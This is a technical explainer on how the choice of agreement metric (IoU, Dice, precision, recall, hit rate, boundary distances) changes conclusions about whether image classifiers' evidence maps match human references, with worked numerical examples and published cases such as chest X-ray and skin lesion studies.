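# How the choice of agreement metric changes conclusions about whether models attend to the same evidence as people

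## What is compared when a model is said to look at the right evidence

An image classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists known cues that models have relied on: pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, the patient's position in scans for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A network that learns such a cue performs well when the cue is present and worse when it is absent. To find out what a model relied on, researchers compute an evidence map, which gives each pixel, patch or word a value for how much it mattered to the model's output. They then calculate an agreement score, which measures how closely the map matches a human reference, such as a doctor's outline of diseased tissue. Several agreement scores are in common use, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

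Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to sort 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients into three tumour types. It was correct on 93.6% of test slices. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, so the team could check whether the network had used the tumours to classify the slices. The highest point of the evidence map lay inside the outline in only 27% of slices, and only 11% of the map's total value fell there. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was 94.9%, but the highest point lay on the tumour in 7% of slices.

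The low score may mean that the network ignored the tumour, but it can also come from a poor map, an unsuitable reference or the scoring rule. Akter and colleagues are therefore right not to conclude that the network ignored the tumour, even though earlier work on the same images had shown that tumour type can be predicted from other cues, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice.

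### How an evidence map is made

The oldest of the common methods uses input gradients. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculates how fast one class's score changes as each pixel changes. Near a given image, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. The resulting map shows the size of each weight but not its sign, so a high value marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the score a lot.

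Class activation mapping, or CAM, works deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied, the model averages each grid to a single number and adds up these numbers, with a separate set of weights for each class. CAM applies the same weights at each location instead:

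M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here f₁ and f₂ are feature maps, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights for the class in question. If f₁ and f₂ are 3 and 1 at some location, and the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, the map's value there is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The map's sum over all locations is proportional to the class score, leaving aside a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map therefore shows how the evidence summed in the score is distributed across the image, so it is not an independent check on the decision.

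CAM needs a network that ends in this averaging step. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score across that map. It then sums the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, leaving only evidence for the class. Both methods give coarse results. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues used, an X-ray 320 pixels wide becomes a 10 × 10 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

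Transformers allow a different kind of map, built from attention weights. These models split an image into patches, or a text into word pieces, and the weights set how much information each piece draws from the others. The simplest map uses the weights from the classifier's summary token to each patch or word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) explains that this can mislead because, after a few layers, every position holds a mixture of the others, so attention to a position is no longer attention to the word that started there. The paper proposes attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all the layers and accounts for the part of the signal that bypasses attention.

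Rollout was tested on a language model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, by blanking out one word at a time to see which words mattered. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the blanking results, and rollout had 0.71. But rollout does not depend on the class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so the same map would have to serve as the evidence for every possible answer.

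Even a class-specific map suits some questions better than others. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". The difference matters for the brain scans, where the network only has to tell one tumour type from another. The tumour's position in the head may help with that, and some of the evidence for position is outside the tumour's outline.

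### Kinds of human reference

Human references record at least three different things.

- Where an object is. Annotators mark it with a mask, a box or a point. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, used the boxes supplied with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a smile detector they built a region around the mouth from existing marks at its corners. A reference of this kind does not record which part of the object a person needs in order to name it.
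- Where people looked. Gaze maps and click maps belong here. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people looked to answer questions about pictures, and found a rank correlation of 0.136 over 1,374 pairs of question and image. Random maps would give zero. People also look at things that turn out not to matter.
- What people judged diagnostic. A reader may highlight the passage that settles a question. In the chest X-ray benchmark that Chapagai and colleagues used, radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding.

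A doctor's outline of a lesion records where the disease is visible, and it records what the doctor needed for the diagnosis only if the instructions asked for that. The outline also depends on the conditions under which it was drawn. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, notes that each of the 984 boxes in one widely used X-ray collection came from a single radiologist who had already seen the label. The same map can score very differently against different references, so a report has to name the one it used.

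### The scoring chain

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, describe an agreement score as the product of a configuration: the map method, the reference, the metric, the choice between a soft and a hard version, and the threshold if there is one. A full comparison adds yardsticks and an average. In order, the steps are:

1. Make the evidence map for a stated class, usually the predicted or the correct one.
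2. Choose the human reference.
3. Decide whether to threshold. Hard scores first cut the map into a yes/no region, while soft scores use its values directly. Practice varies: Zhou and colleagues cut at 20% of the map's maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%, and Bang and colleagues, in their digit experiment, at one standard deviation above the mean.
4. Compute the score.
5. Compare it with chance and with what people achieve on the same images.
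6. Average over images.

A small example shows how much step 4 can matter. Suppose the map is a 10 × 10 grid and the lesion covers 8 of its 100 cells. Thresholding the map at half its maximum value leaves 12 cells, 6 of them on the lesion. Intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the area that either region covers, is 6 / (12 + 8 − 6) = 0.43. Dice, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, is 12 / 20 = 0.60. The map's values add up to 20, of which 5 falls on the lesion, so the inside share is 0.25. The cell with the highest value is on the lesion, so the image counts as a hit. The hit rate is the fraction of all images that are hits.

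These numbers are hard to interpret without step 5. A map with the same value everywhere would have an inside share of 0.08 here, so 0.25 is about three times the chance level. Radiologists don't score perfectly either. On 520 chest X-ray findings, Chapagai and colleagues report a hit rate of 0.888 for radiologists and 0.575 for Grad-CAM on their convolutional network.

Averaging also involves a choice. Qiu distinguishes an average over all 984 boxes from an average over the eight findings they represent. Averaging over boxes gives the most frequent finding more than twice the weight of the rarest.

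The choice of metric should depend on the claim being tested. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) rejects IoU for patches of tumour tissue, because seeing part of a tumour is enough to classify the patch. Instead, it checks whether the strongest part of the map touches the tumour at all. That test is reasonable for the claim that the model used some of the tumour, but very lenient for the claim that it used the tumour and little else.

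### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

An agreement score measures how well a map matches a human reference, a property the literature often calls "plausibility". Faithfulness is whether the map shows what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard for faithfulness, under which the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020.

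An evidence map can be faithful to a model and still disagree with people, because the model itself may use different evidence. Bang and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits in images with a coloured square in the corner. During training, the square's colour matched the digit for one network and was random for the other. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images with matching colours. The highest point of the evidence map fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained on random colours and in 4.8% for the network trained on matching colours. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test images, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours dropped to 46%, which confirmed that it had been relying on the square.

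The reverse inference, from high agreement to proper use of the evidence, is much weaker, partly because a shortcut can lie inside the reference region. Most of the collapsed-lung X-rays that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined contain a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and the model did far worse on patients without one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, MedCLIP, which was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, even among patients who did not have the condition. The tube runs into the space around the lung that a radiologist would outline, so a map that peaks on the tube can count as a hit.

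The evidence map can also change more than the model does. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts, such as a coloured patch that usually matched the right answer. Training that pushed the evidence maps towards the clothing raised the inside share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, mainly by cutting away the background, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

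Testing faithfulness means intervening on the input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if a ball was still visible. The drops in probability form an occlusion map, which researchers can correlate with the evidence map. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which was higher than CAM's 0.208 but still low.

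Deletion tests extend the idea by removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracking the model's predicted probability. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the probability falls faster. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) reports an area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for a random order. The random order serves as a control because removing enough of any image will eventually ruin the prediction.

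Occlusion has its own weaknesses. A half-covered image may be unlike anything in the training data, which is why *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) calls its own occlusion tests inconclusive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that results depend on details such as what replaces the deleted pixels, and that different faithfulness scores did not measure the same thing. In the brain-scan study, for example, a training method that raised the hit rate from 27% to 36% improved the score for restoring pixels, worsened the score for deleting them and left a third test unchanged. Occlusion is still better evidence than agreement of what a model used, because it measures the model's response.

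### Levels, rankings and trends

Published conclusions about agreement take three forms. A level conclusion describes one model ("the model is aligned"), a ranking compares models ("A is more aligned than B"), and a trend relates agreement to another variable across many models ("alignment falls as accuracy rises"). A flip is a change of metric or scoring rule that reverses one of these conclusions, beyond sampling error, while the models, images and evidence maps stay the same.

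A conclusion about a model's level of agreement with people needs a threshold. The radiograph network's hit rate of 0.575 is above a threshold of 0.5 but below the radiologists' rate of 0.888, so calling the network "aligned" without giving a threshold is too vague to test. Once the threshold is explicit, such as "better than chance", the choice of metric changes the conclusion if the model exceeds the threshold on one defensible metric and falls below it on another.

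Rankings can flip even when the maps contain no noise. Take the 8-cell lesion again, and suppose that each model's map has one constant value on the cells it marks and zero elsewhere:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells marked | 2, both on the lesion | 16, including all 8 on the lesion |
| IoU | 2 / 8 = 0.25 | 8 / 16 = 0.50 |
| Inside share | 2 / 2 = 1.00 | 8 / 16 = 0.50 |

IoU ranks B higher because B covers the whole lesion, while the inside share ranks A higher because A marks nothing outside it. If this pattern held over enough images, both rankings would be statistically reliable, and choosing between them would depend on what "more aligned" was supposed to mean.

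The same mechanism can reverse a trend. Researchers look for a link between agreement and accuracy in collections of models like the 195 ImageNet classifiers that Bang and colleagues scored. If more accurate models tended to have tighter maps, like A's, the inside share could rise with accuracy while IoU fell. A trend flips when its direction changes. If it only weakens until the data no longer rule out zero, the conclusion has lost support but has not flipped. The same is true of a ranking that becomes a tie.

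Some reversals have other causes. Using the same score on different data, Chapagai and colleagues found that maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at one hospital and fewer at another. Qiu describes a map method that improved overlap with radiologists' boxes in an exploratory analysis but was the least faithful of three methods under occlusion. Both results can be true because a map can match the radiologists' boxes without accurately showing what the model relied on.

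## Overlap scores and the size of the object

Six common agreement scores measure how closely a model's evidence matches a human reference, but they differ in what they count as a mismatch. In the formulas below, S is the area of the model's region, H is the area of the human reference, and B is the area they share, all in pixels.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | B / S | How much of the model's region lies inside the reference? |
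| Recall | B / H | How much of the reference does the model's region cover? |
| IoU | B / (S + H − B) | How close are the two regions to being identical? |
| Dice | 2B / (S + H) | The same question as IoU, on a different scale |
| Inside share | map total inside the reference / map total | How much of the evidence, weighted by its strength, lies inside? |
| Hit rate | images with the highest point inside the reference / all images | How often does the strongest evidence lie inside? |

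Precision, recall, IoU and Dice are hard scores. Segmentation researchers also call IoU the "Jaccard index", Dice the "F1 score" and recall "sensitivity". *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) calls precision "saliency coverage" and recall "ground truth coverage".

The inside share is precision weighted by the map's values. The two are equal if the map has the same value throughout the model's region and zero elsewhere. If instead 5 cells inside the reference have a value of 3 and 5 cells outside it have a value of 1, precision is 5 / 10 = 0.50, but the inside share is 15 / 20 = 0.75, because the cells with higher values are inside.

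IoU combines precision and recall. Dividing S + H − B by B gives:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

IoU is never higher than the lower of precision and recall, so a high IoU requires both to be high. A low IoU does not show which of the two is low, and neither does a low Dice score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

### When Dice and IoU disagree

On a single image, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores always put a pair of maps in the same order and differ only in scale. *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) shows that the gap between them is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, which occurs when IoU is 0.41 and Dice is 0.59. For very poor matches, Dice is almost twice IoU.

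Averages over images can order models differently, because the relationship is a curve. Raising IoU from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.15 to Dice, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.06. Dice therefore gives relatively more credit for improving the worst matches. Two images are enough to produce a reversal:

| | IoU, image 1 | IoU, image 2 | Mean IoU | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
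| Model B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Model B has the higher mean IoU and Model A the higher mean Dice. *Optimizing the Dice Score and Jaccard Index for Medical Image Segmentation* (2019) relates the two means using Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. By this result, if the mean Dice is D, the mean IoU is at least D / (2 − D), but it can be higher. Model B's mean IoU is 0.55, well above its guaranteed minimum of 0.42.

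Such reversals occur only when the models differ in consistency as well as in average quality. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) notes that Dice and IoU typically give the same ranking, so using both adds no information. Reporting both therefore does not test a conclusion against an independent score. Precision and recall are a better pair because changing the size of the model's region often moves them in opposite directions.

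Some software adds up the pixels from all images before computing an overlap score. Reinke and colleagues give the example of TorchMetrics, a popular library that calculated Dice this way by default. Dice and IoU then always rank models in the same order, but the images with the largest objects dominate the result.

### Why small objects get lower scores

Take a square reference with sides of n pixels, and a model's region of the same size and shape that sits one pixel to the right. The shared area is n(n − 1). The combined area is 2n² − n(n − 1), which equals n(n + 1). Dividing one by the other gives:

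IoU = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

For n = 5 this is 4 / 6 = 0.67, and for n = 50 it is 49 / 51 = 0.96. The same one-pixel error lowers the small square's score more than eight times as much as the large square's.

If the model's region and the human's are both squares n pixels wide, and one is shifted horizontally or vertically by k pixels, with k smaller than n, their IoU is (n − k) / (n + k). Errors of many pixels are normal for class activation maps. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray network has 32-pixel cells, so an error of half a cell is 16 pixels. That error would give an IoU of 24 / 56 = 0.43 for a square lesion 40 pixels wide, and 144 / 176 = 0.82 for one 160 pixels wide.

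A mismatch in size also limits the score, even if the position is perfect. Suppose the model's region is r times as large as the reference, where r is at least 1. The shared area cannot be larger than H, and the combined area cannot be smaller than rH. So:

IoU ≤ H / rH = 1 / r

If a region is larger than the reference, with r times its area, its IoU cannot exceed 1/r, and it reaches this limit when it contains the whole reference. A region twice as wide and twice as tall as the reference lesion has r = 4, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.25 however well it is centred. A region with a quarter of the reference's area has the same limit. If a study counts a map as correct only when IoU is at least 0.5, every region with more than twice or less than half the area of the reference fails, wherever it is placed.

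This makes it risky to compare IoU between kinds of object. A model may have a lower IoU on lung nodules than on enlarged hearts just because nodules are smaller, which matters for the radiograph studies discussed later. Comparing two models on the same images is safer because both are scored against the same references. But even if both models' maps are centred on the same spot, their IoU can still differ if one map is more spread out.

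### Small maps inside the reference and large maps around it

For example, an image might have 100 cells, 10 of them in the reference. One map marks 4 cells, all inside the reference. Another marks 20 cells, including all 10 in the reference.

| | 4-cell map | 20-cell map |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 / 4 = 1.00 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |
| Recall | 4 / 10 = 0.40 | 10 / 10 = 1.00 |
| IoU | 4 / 10 = 0.40 | 10 / 20 = 0.50 |
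| Dice | 8 / 14 = 0.57 | 20 / 30 = 0.67 |

The larger map scores higher on IoU and the smaller one on precision, but a small change in threshold could reverse the IoU result. A map of s cells inside a reference of h cells has an IoU of s / h, and a map of b cells that contains the reference has an IoU of h / b. The smaller map therefore has the higher IoU when s × b is greater than h². Here s × b is 4 × 20 = 80 and h² is 100, so the larger map scores higher. If a slightly lower threshold had left 6 cells in the smaller map, all still inside the reference, its IoU would have been 0.60 and it would have scored higher on both metrics.

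The ranking by precision does not depend on such details, but a map can get a perfect precision score by marking a single cell inside the reference. Recall has the opposite weakness, since a map that marks the whole image gets a recall of 1.00. In this example, the precision and IoU of that map would both be 0.10.

Researchers who want a single number can state how much weight each side should have. The Fβ score does this:

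Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the Fβ score equals Dice. A smaller β gives more weight to precision. At β = 0.5, the 4-cell map scores 0.77 and the 20-cell map 0.56, which reverses their order under Dice. Choosing β means deciding whether it is worse for a model to use something outside the reference or to leave part of the reference unused.

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its face, the face takes up 15% of a mask drawn around the whole dog, and the evidence map marks exactly the face. Precision is 1.00 and the image counts as a hit, but IoU is 0.15. The IoU correctly reflects that the face is much smaller than the dog. It doesn't show that the model used the background, or that it used different evidence from people, who can also recognise a dog by its face.

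Precision, the inside share or the hit rate is suitable for testing whether a model relies on the dog and not on its surroundings, and IoU is suitable for testing whether it relies on the whole dog. Recall matters most when a part the model doesn't use could change the answer, as with a skin lesion that has signs of cancer at one edge.

### The catalogue of segmentation pitfalls

Segmentation researchers met these problems earlier, because their models produce outlines that someone has to score. Reinke and colleagues assembled a consortium of 62 experts, surveyed them in several rounds and invited comments from the wider research community. The result is a catalogue of 37 sources of pitfalls. An earlier version, by Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2021), in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics*, explains many of them with small worked pictures. Several apply directly to evidence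 maps:

- Small structures. Two predictions that differ by a single pixel can have very different Dice and IoU scores if the structure is small. The experts consider this undesirable, since the true outline is often uncertain by more than a pixel. If a dataset contains only tiny structures, they suggest treating the task as detection, where the aim is to find each object, instead of segmentation.
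- Structures of different sizes. In one example with three large structures and one small one, each in its own image, the average Dice is 0.82. Separate averages show that the result for the small structure is much worse. When several structures share an image, the large one dominates: a prediction that is perfect on three small structures can score lower than one that is perfect only on the large structure.
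- Complex shapes. Five predictions with completely different shapes can have exactly the same Dice and IoU. For a branching structure, a prediction that misses the fine branches can score the same as one that follows them. Boundary scores and a version of Dice based on centre lines can tell such predictions apart.
- Regions that are slightly too large or too small. One extra layer of pixels costs less than one missing layer.

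When two maps misplace an object's edge by the same distance, IoU is higher for the one that is too large than for the one that is too small, especially if the object is small. For a 10 × 10 square, a prediction with one layer missing all round is 8 × 8 and has an IoU of 64 / 100 = 0.64. With one extra layer, it is 12 × 12 and has an IoU of 100 / 144 = 0.69. For a 4 × 4 square, the two values are 0.25 and 0.44.

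These geometric facts hold for any two regions, whether the model's region is an outline or a thresholded evidence map. The catalogue's judgements about which prediction is better apply less readily to evidence maps. A segmentation model is supposed to reproduce the outline, so leaving out a branch of a blood vessel is an error. A classifier may need only the trunk, in which case an evidence map without the branches would be accurate. Reinke and colleagues list choosing the wrong problem category as a pitfall, and scoring an evidence map as though it were an attempted outline can be an example.

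### Reading precision and recall together

*Shared Interest* avoids some of this trouble by reporting IoU, precision and recall for every image. Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the model's answer was right, which gives eight patterns:

| Scores | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High precision, low recall | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
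| High recall, low precision | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Identifying a tractor by its tyre is an example of "sufficient subset". Using both a streetcar and its tracks is "context dependent", and identifying a snowmobile from a helmet is "sufficient context". For wrong answers, a "confuser" may reveal a problem with the label. In one image labelled "moped", the model used the right object but answered "motor scooter".

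An image can fit more than one pattern. IoU cannot exceed precision or recall, so every image with a low value for either also has a low IoU if the same cut-off applies to all three. The tractor would then fit the definition of "sufficient context" as well as "sufficient subset", although the model used nothing outside the tractor. Checking precision and recall first helps avoid wrongly attributing a low IoU to the background.

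A dermatologist's reactions show why the difference matters. Boggust and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, and compared its evidence with outlines of the lesions. The dermatologist then explored examples of the patterns for 30 minutes:

- Where the model used only part of a lesion, the dermatologist agreed with its answers but worried that there were signs of cancer in the unused part.
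- Where the model used the lesion and the skin around it, the dermatologist was interested rather than suspicious, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge.
- Where the model relied on skin far from the lesion or on artefacts in the photograph, a few cases were tolerable. After seeing how many there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model."

Any of these situations can produce a low IoU. Judging by one expert's view of one network, the score alone would not have supported the decision.

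Other users need only precision or only recall. One researcher had helped develop a method that looks for the smallest set of words sufficient for a model's prediction. The researcher's team was already using a score equivalent to precision, which makes sense because a minimal set should not be expected to cover everything a person highlighted.

### Comparing models and comparing regions

Bang and colleagues score a model by its average IoU over a dataset and its hit rate. They say they use both because IoU is low when a model uses only part of an object, while the hit rate depends on a single point and is more vulnerable to noise.

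Both scores fall when a model has learned an obvious shortcut. In the experiment with coloured squares beside handwritten digits, mean IoU with the digit was 0.294 for the network trained on random colours and 0.087 for the one trained on matching colours. The team also trained one smile detector on balanced data and another on data in which people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair were not. The biased detector was correct on 93.6% of test images with a similar bias, but its IoU with the mouth was 0.005 and its hit rate was zero, compared with 0.175 and 0.263 for the balanced detector.

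The absolute values are much less informative. For the digit network that relied on the coloured square, the map's highest point fell on the square in 93.7% of images, but the mean IoU with the square was only 0.222. A reader who saw only the IoU might think the square played a minor role.

Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.902 between mean IoU and hit rate, and concluded that the two are interchangeable for comparing models. This conclusion is reasonable for broad trends but too strong for individual pairs of models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.902 implies that about one pair in seven switches order between the two scores. That is about 2,600 of the 18,915 pairs, though many of them would be close to ties.

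The mix of models may also raise the correlation. Transformers had lower scores than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly because gradient maps of transformers often consist of rectangular patches. A gap between groups that appears in both scores raises the overall correlation, even if the scores agree less well within each group.

The map method also affects IoU, which ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Differences in area may explain part of this gap. If thresholding leaves 15% of an image's pixels and the reference box fills half the image, IoU cannot exceed 0.30, even when every remaining pixel is inside the box.

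A further experiment shows where the choice between IoU and hit rate does change the answer. Bang and colleagues trained three smile detectors in the same way, all with an accuracy of 92–93%, and compared their Grad-CAM maps with several regions of the face:

| Model | Score | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | IoU | 0.312 | 0.080 | 0.131 |
| A | Hit rate | 0.840 | 0.020 | 0.994 |
| B | IoU | 0.022 | 0.237 | 0.236 |
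| B | Hit rate | 0.002 | 0.543 | 1.000 |
| C | IoU | 0.151 | 0.172 | 0.201 |
| C | Hit rate | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.999 |

For any one region, the models rank in the same order on both scores. On the mouth, for example, Model A is first, Model C second and Model B last. But the region a given model matches best can depend on the score. Model A's best match is the mouth on IoU and the skin on hit rate. Model C matches the nose better than the mouth on IoU and the mouth better than the nose on hit rate, although its IoU scores for the two differ by only 0.021.

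Region size explains the result for Model A. The skin region contains the smaller regions, so a peak on the mouth also counts as a hit on the skin. But a compact map around the mouth covers little of the face, so its IoU with the skin is low. Comparing models on one region holds the size of the reference constant, unlike comparing regions within one model.

### A comparison across architectures

Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, used the same three scores to ask whether convolutional networks or transformers agree more with people. They tested two of each on 100 ImageNet images, five from each of 20 classes. The references were masks that combine several people's judgements from an earlier user study. The team made the evidence maps with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, a gradient-based method that assigns importance to whole regions of an image. The mean scores were:

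| Map method | Model | Type | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | Swin-T | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.255 | 0.109 |
| XRAI | CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.271 | 0.103 |
| XRAI | ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.435 | 0.253 |
| XRAI | EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Grad-CAM | Swin-T | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.511 | 0.347 |
| Grad-CAM | CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.273 | 0.142 |
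| Grad-CAM | ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.466 | 0.287 |
| Grad-CAM | EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.264 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree with people more than transformers do under XRAI, and that transformers agree more under Grad-CAM. Their results support only the first conclusion. Under XRAI, both convolutional networks had a significantly higher IoU than both transformers. Under Grad-CAM, the transformer Swin-T had the highest IoU, but its lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant, and the other transformer, CaiT, was significantly below both convolutional networks. The average IoU under Grad-CAM was slightly higher for the convolutional networks (0.203) than for the transformers (0.183).

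The choice among the three scores hardly matters here. Under Grad-CAM, all three rank the models in the same order. Under XRAI, the only change is that the two transformers swap places on recall, and their IoU scores were not significantly different. The map method matters much more, since Swin-T has the lowest IoU under XRAI and the highest under Grad-CAM.

Precision is higher than recall in every row, which suggests that the marked regions were generally smaller than the human masks. This size difference alone limits IoU. For Swin-T under XRAI, mean recall was 0.109, so mean IoU could not have exceeded 0.109 even if every marked pixel had been inside the mask.

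## Boundary and distance scores

Overlap scores count mismatched pixels but ignore how far those pixels are from the other region. If a model's region misses the human reference completely, IoU is 0 whether the region lies just beside the reference or at the far end of the image. Segmentation researchers therefore also use scores that compare the edges of the two regions. Most of these scores use the distance from each point on one edge to the nearest point on the other, measured in both directions.

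| Score | Calculation | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | The largest of all the distances | Overlap scores don't show how far away an error is |
| 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) | The 95th percentile of the distances in each direction, then the larger of the two | One outlying pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance |
| Average surface distance | The mean of the distances in both directions | Overlap scores don't show how far the edges typically are from each other |
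| Normalised surface distance (NSD) | The fraction of both edges that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other edge | Overlap scores penalise differences as small as those between two careful annotators |
| Boundary IoU | IoU of the two bands of pixels just inside each region's edge | IoU barely changes when the edge of a large object is wrong |

For the first three scores, 0 is perfect and there is no upper limit. NSD (also called "surface Dice") and Boundary IoU range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

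The need for a tolerance is clearest with small structures. In one example from Reinke and colleagues, two annotators' outlines differ only slightly at the edge, yet their Dice score is 0.7. A model could not be expected to score 1 against either outline. NSD with a tolerance of one pixel doesn't penalise such differences.

In *Boundary IoU*, Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) addressed the opposite problem, that IoU is too lenient on large objects. They compared two people's outlines of a fridge and of a wing less than a hundredth of the fridge's size. For both objects, the outlines differed by a similar number of pixels, but IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing. Boundary IoU was 0.87 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing.

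In the previous section, a one-pixel shift gave IoUs of 0.67 and 0.96 for squares 5 and 50 pixels wide. With a band 2 pixels wide, Boundary IoU is 0.60 for both squares because it excludes the large square's interior.

Researchers choose the width of the band. Cheng and colleagues recommend 2% of the image diagonal for everyday photographs, which averaged about 15 pixels in their data. At that width, two experts' outlines of the same objects had a median Boundary IoU above 0.9.

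### The effect of a stray pixel

Suppose the reference is a 20 × 20 square, and a model predicts it perfectly but adds one stray pixel 60 pixels away.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| IoU | 400 / 401 = 0.998 |
| Hausdorff distance | 60 |
| HD95 | 0 |
| Average surface distance | 60 / 153 = 0.39 |
| NSD, tolerance of 2 pixels | 152 / 153 = 0.99 |
| Boundary IoU, band of 2 pixels | 144 / 145 = 0.99 |

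The square has 76 edge pixels, and the stray pixel counts as a 77th. Of the 77 distances from the prediction to the reference, 76 are 0 and one is 60. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these, 60. HD95 is the 95th percentile, which is 0 because the stray pixel makes up only 1.3% of the predicted edge.

The maximum distance can also be large between outlines drawn by different people. For the liver, *3D Segmentation in the Clinic* (2026) gives human-observer reference values of 1.0 mm for the average surface distance and 19 mm for the maximum.

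HD95 tolerates outliers only up to a point. With four stray pixels, they are exactly 5% of the predicted edge and HD95 is still 0. With five, it can jump to 60, although IoU is still 0.988. Whether it does depends on the software. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined 11 open-source tools and found several definitions of HD95. Applied to the square with five stray pixels, three of them give:

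| Rule | Tools | HD95 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger of the two directions | MONAI, Metrics Reloaded | 60 |
| Average the two directions | Plastimatch | 30 |
| Pool the distances from both directions | MedPy, seg-metrics | 0 |

The tools also differ in how they find an edge. On real medical outlines, their results for the same pair of regions sometimes differed by more than 100 mm. Podobnik and Vrtovec warn that switching tools alone can produce a statistically significant "improvement". A paper that reports a distance should therefore name the software and its version.

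A small change in tolerance can also make NSD jump, an effect that *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) traces to the pixel grid. Distances between pixels can only take certain values, such as 1, 1.41, 2 and 2.24. Raising the tolerance from 1.0 to 1.4 pixels therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.5 can bring many more edge points within tolerance.

### Empty regions

A distance to an empty region is undefined. An evidence map can produce an empty region if no value reaches a fixed threshold, or if Grad-CAM computes only negative totals and sets them all to zero. Researchers can give an empty prediction the worst possible IoU score, 0, but distances have no worst score, so researchers have to choose a convention.

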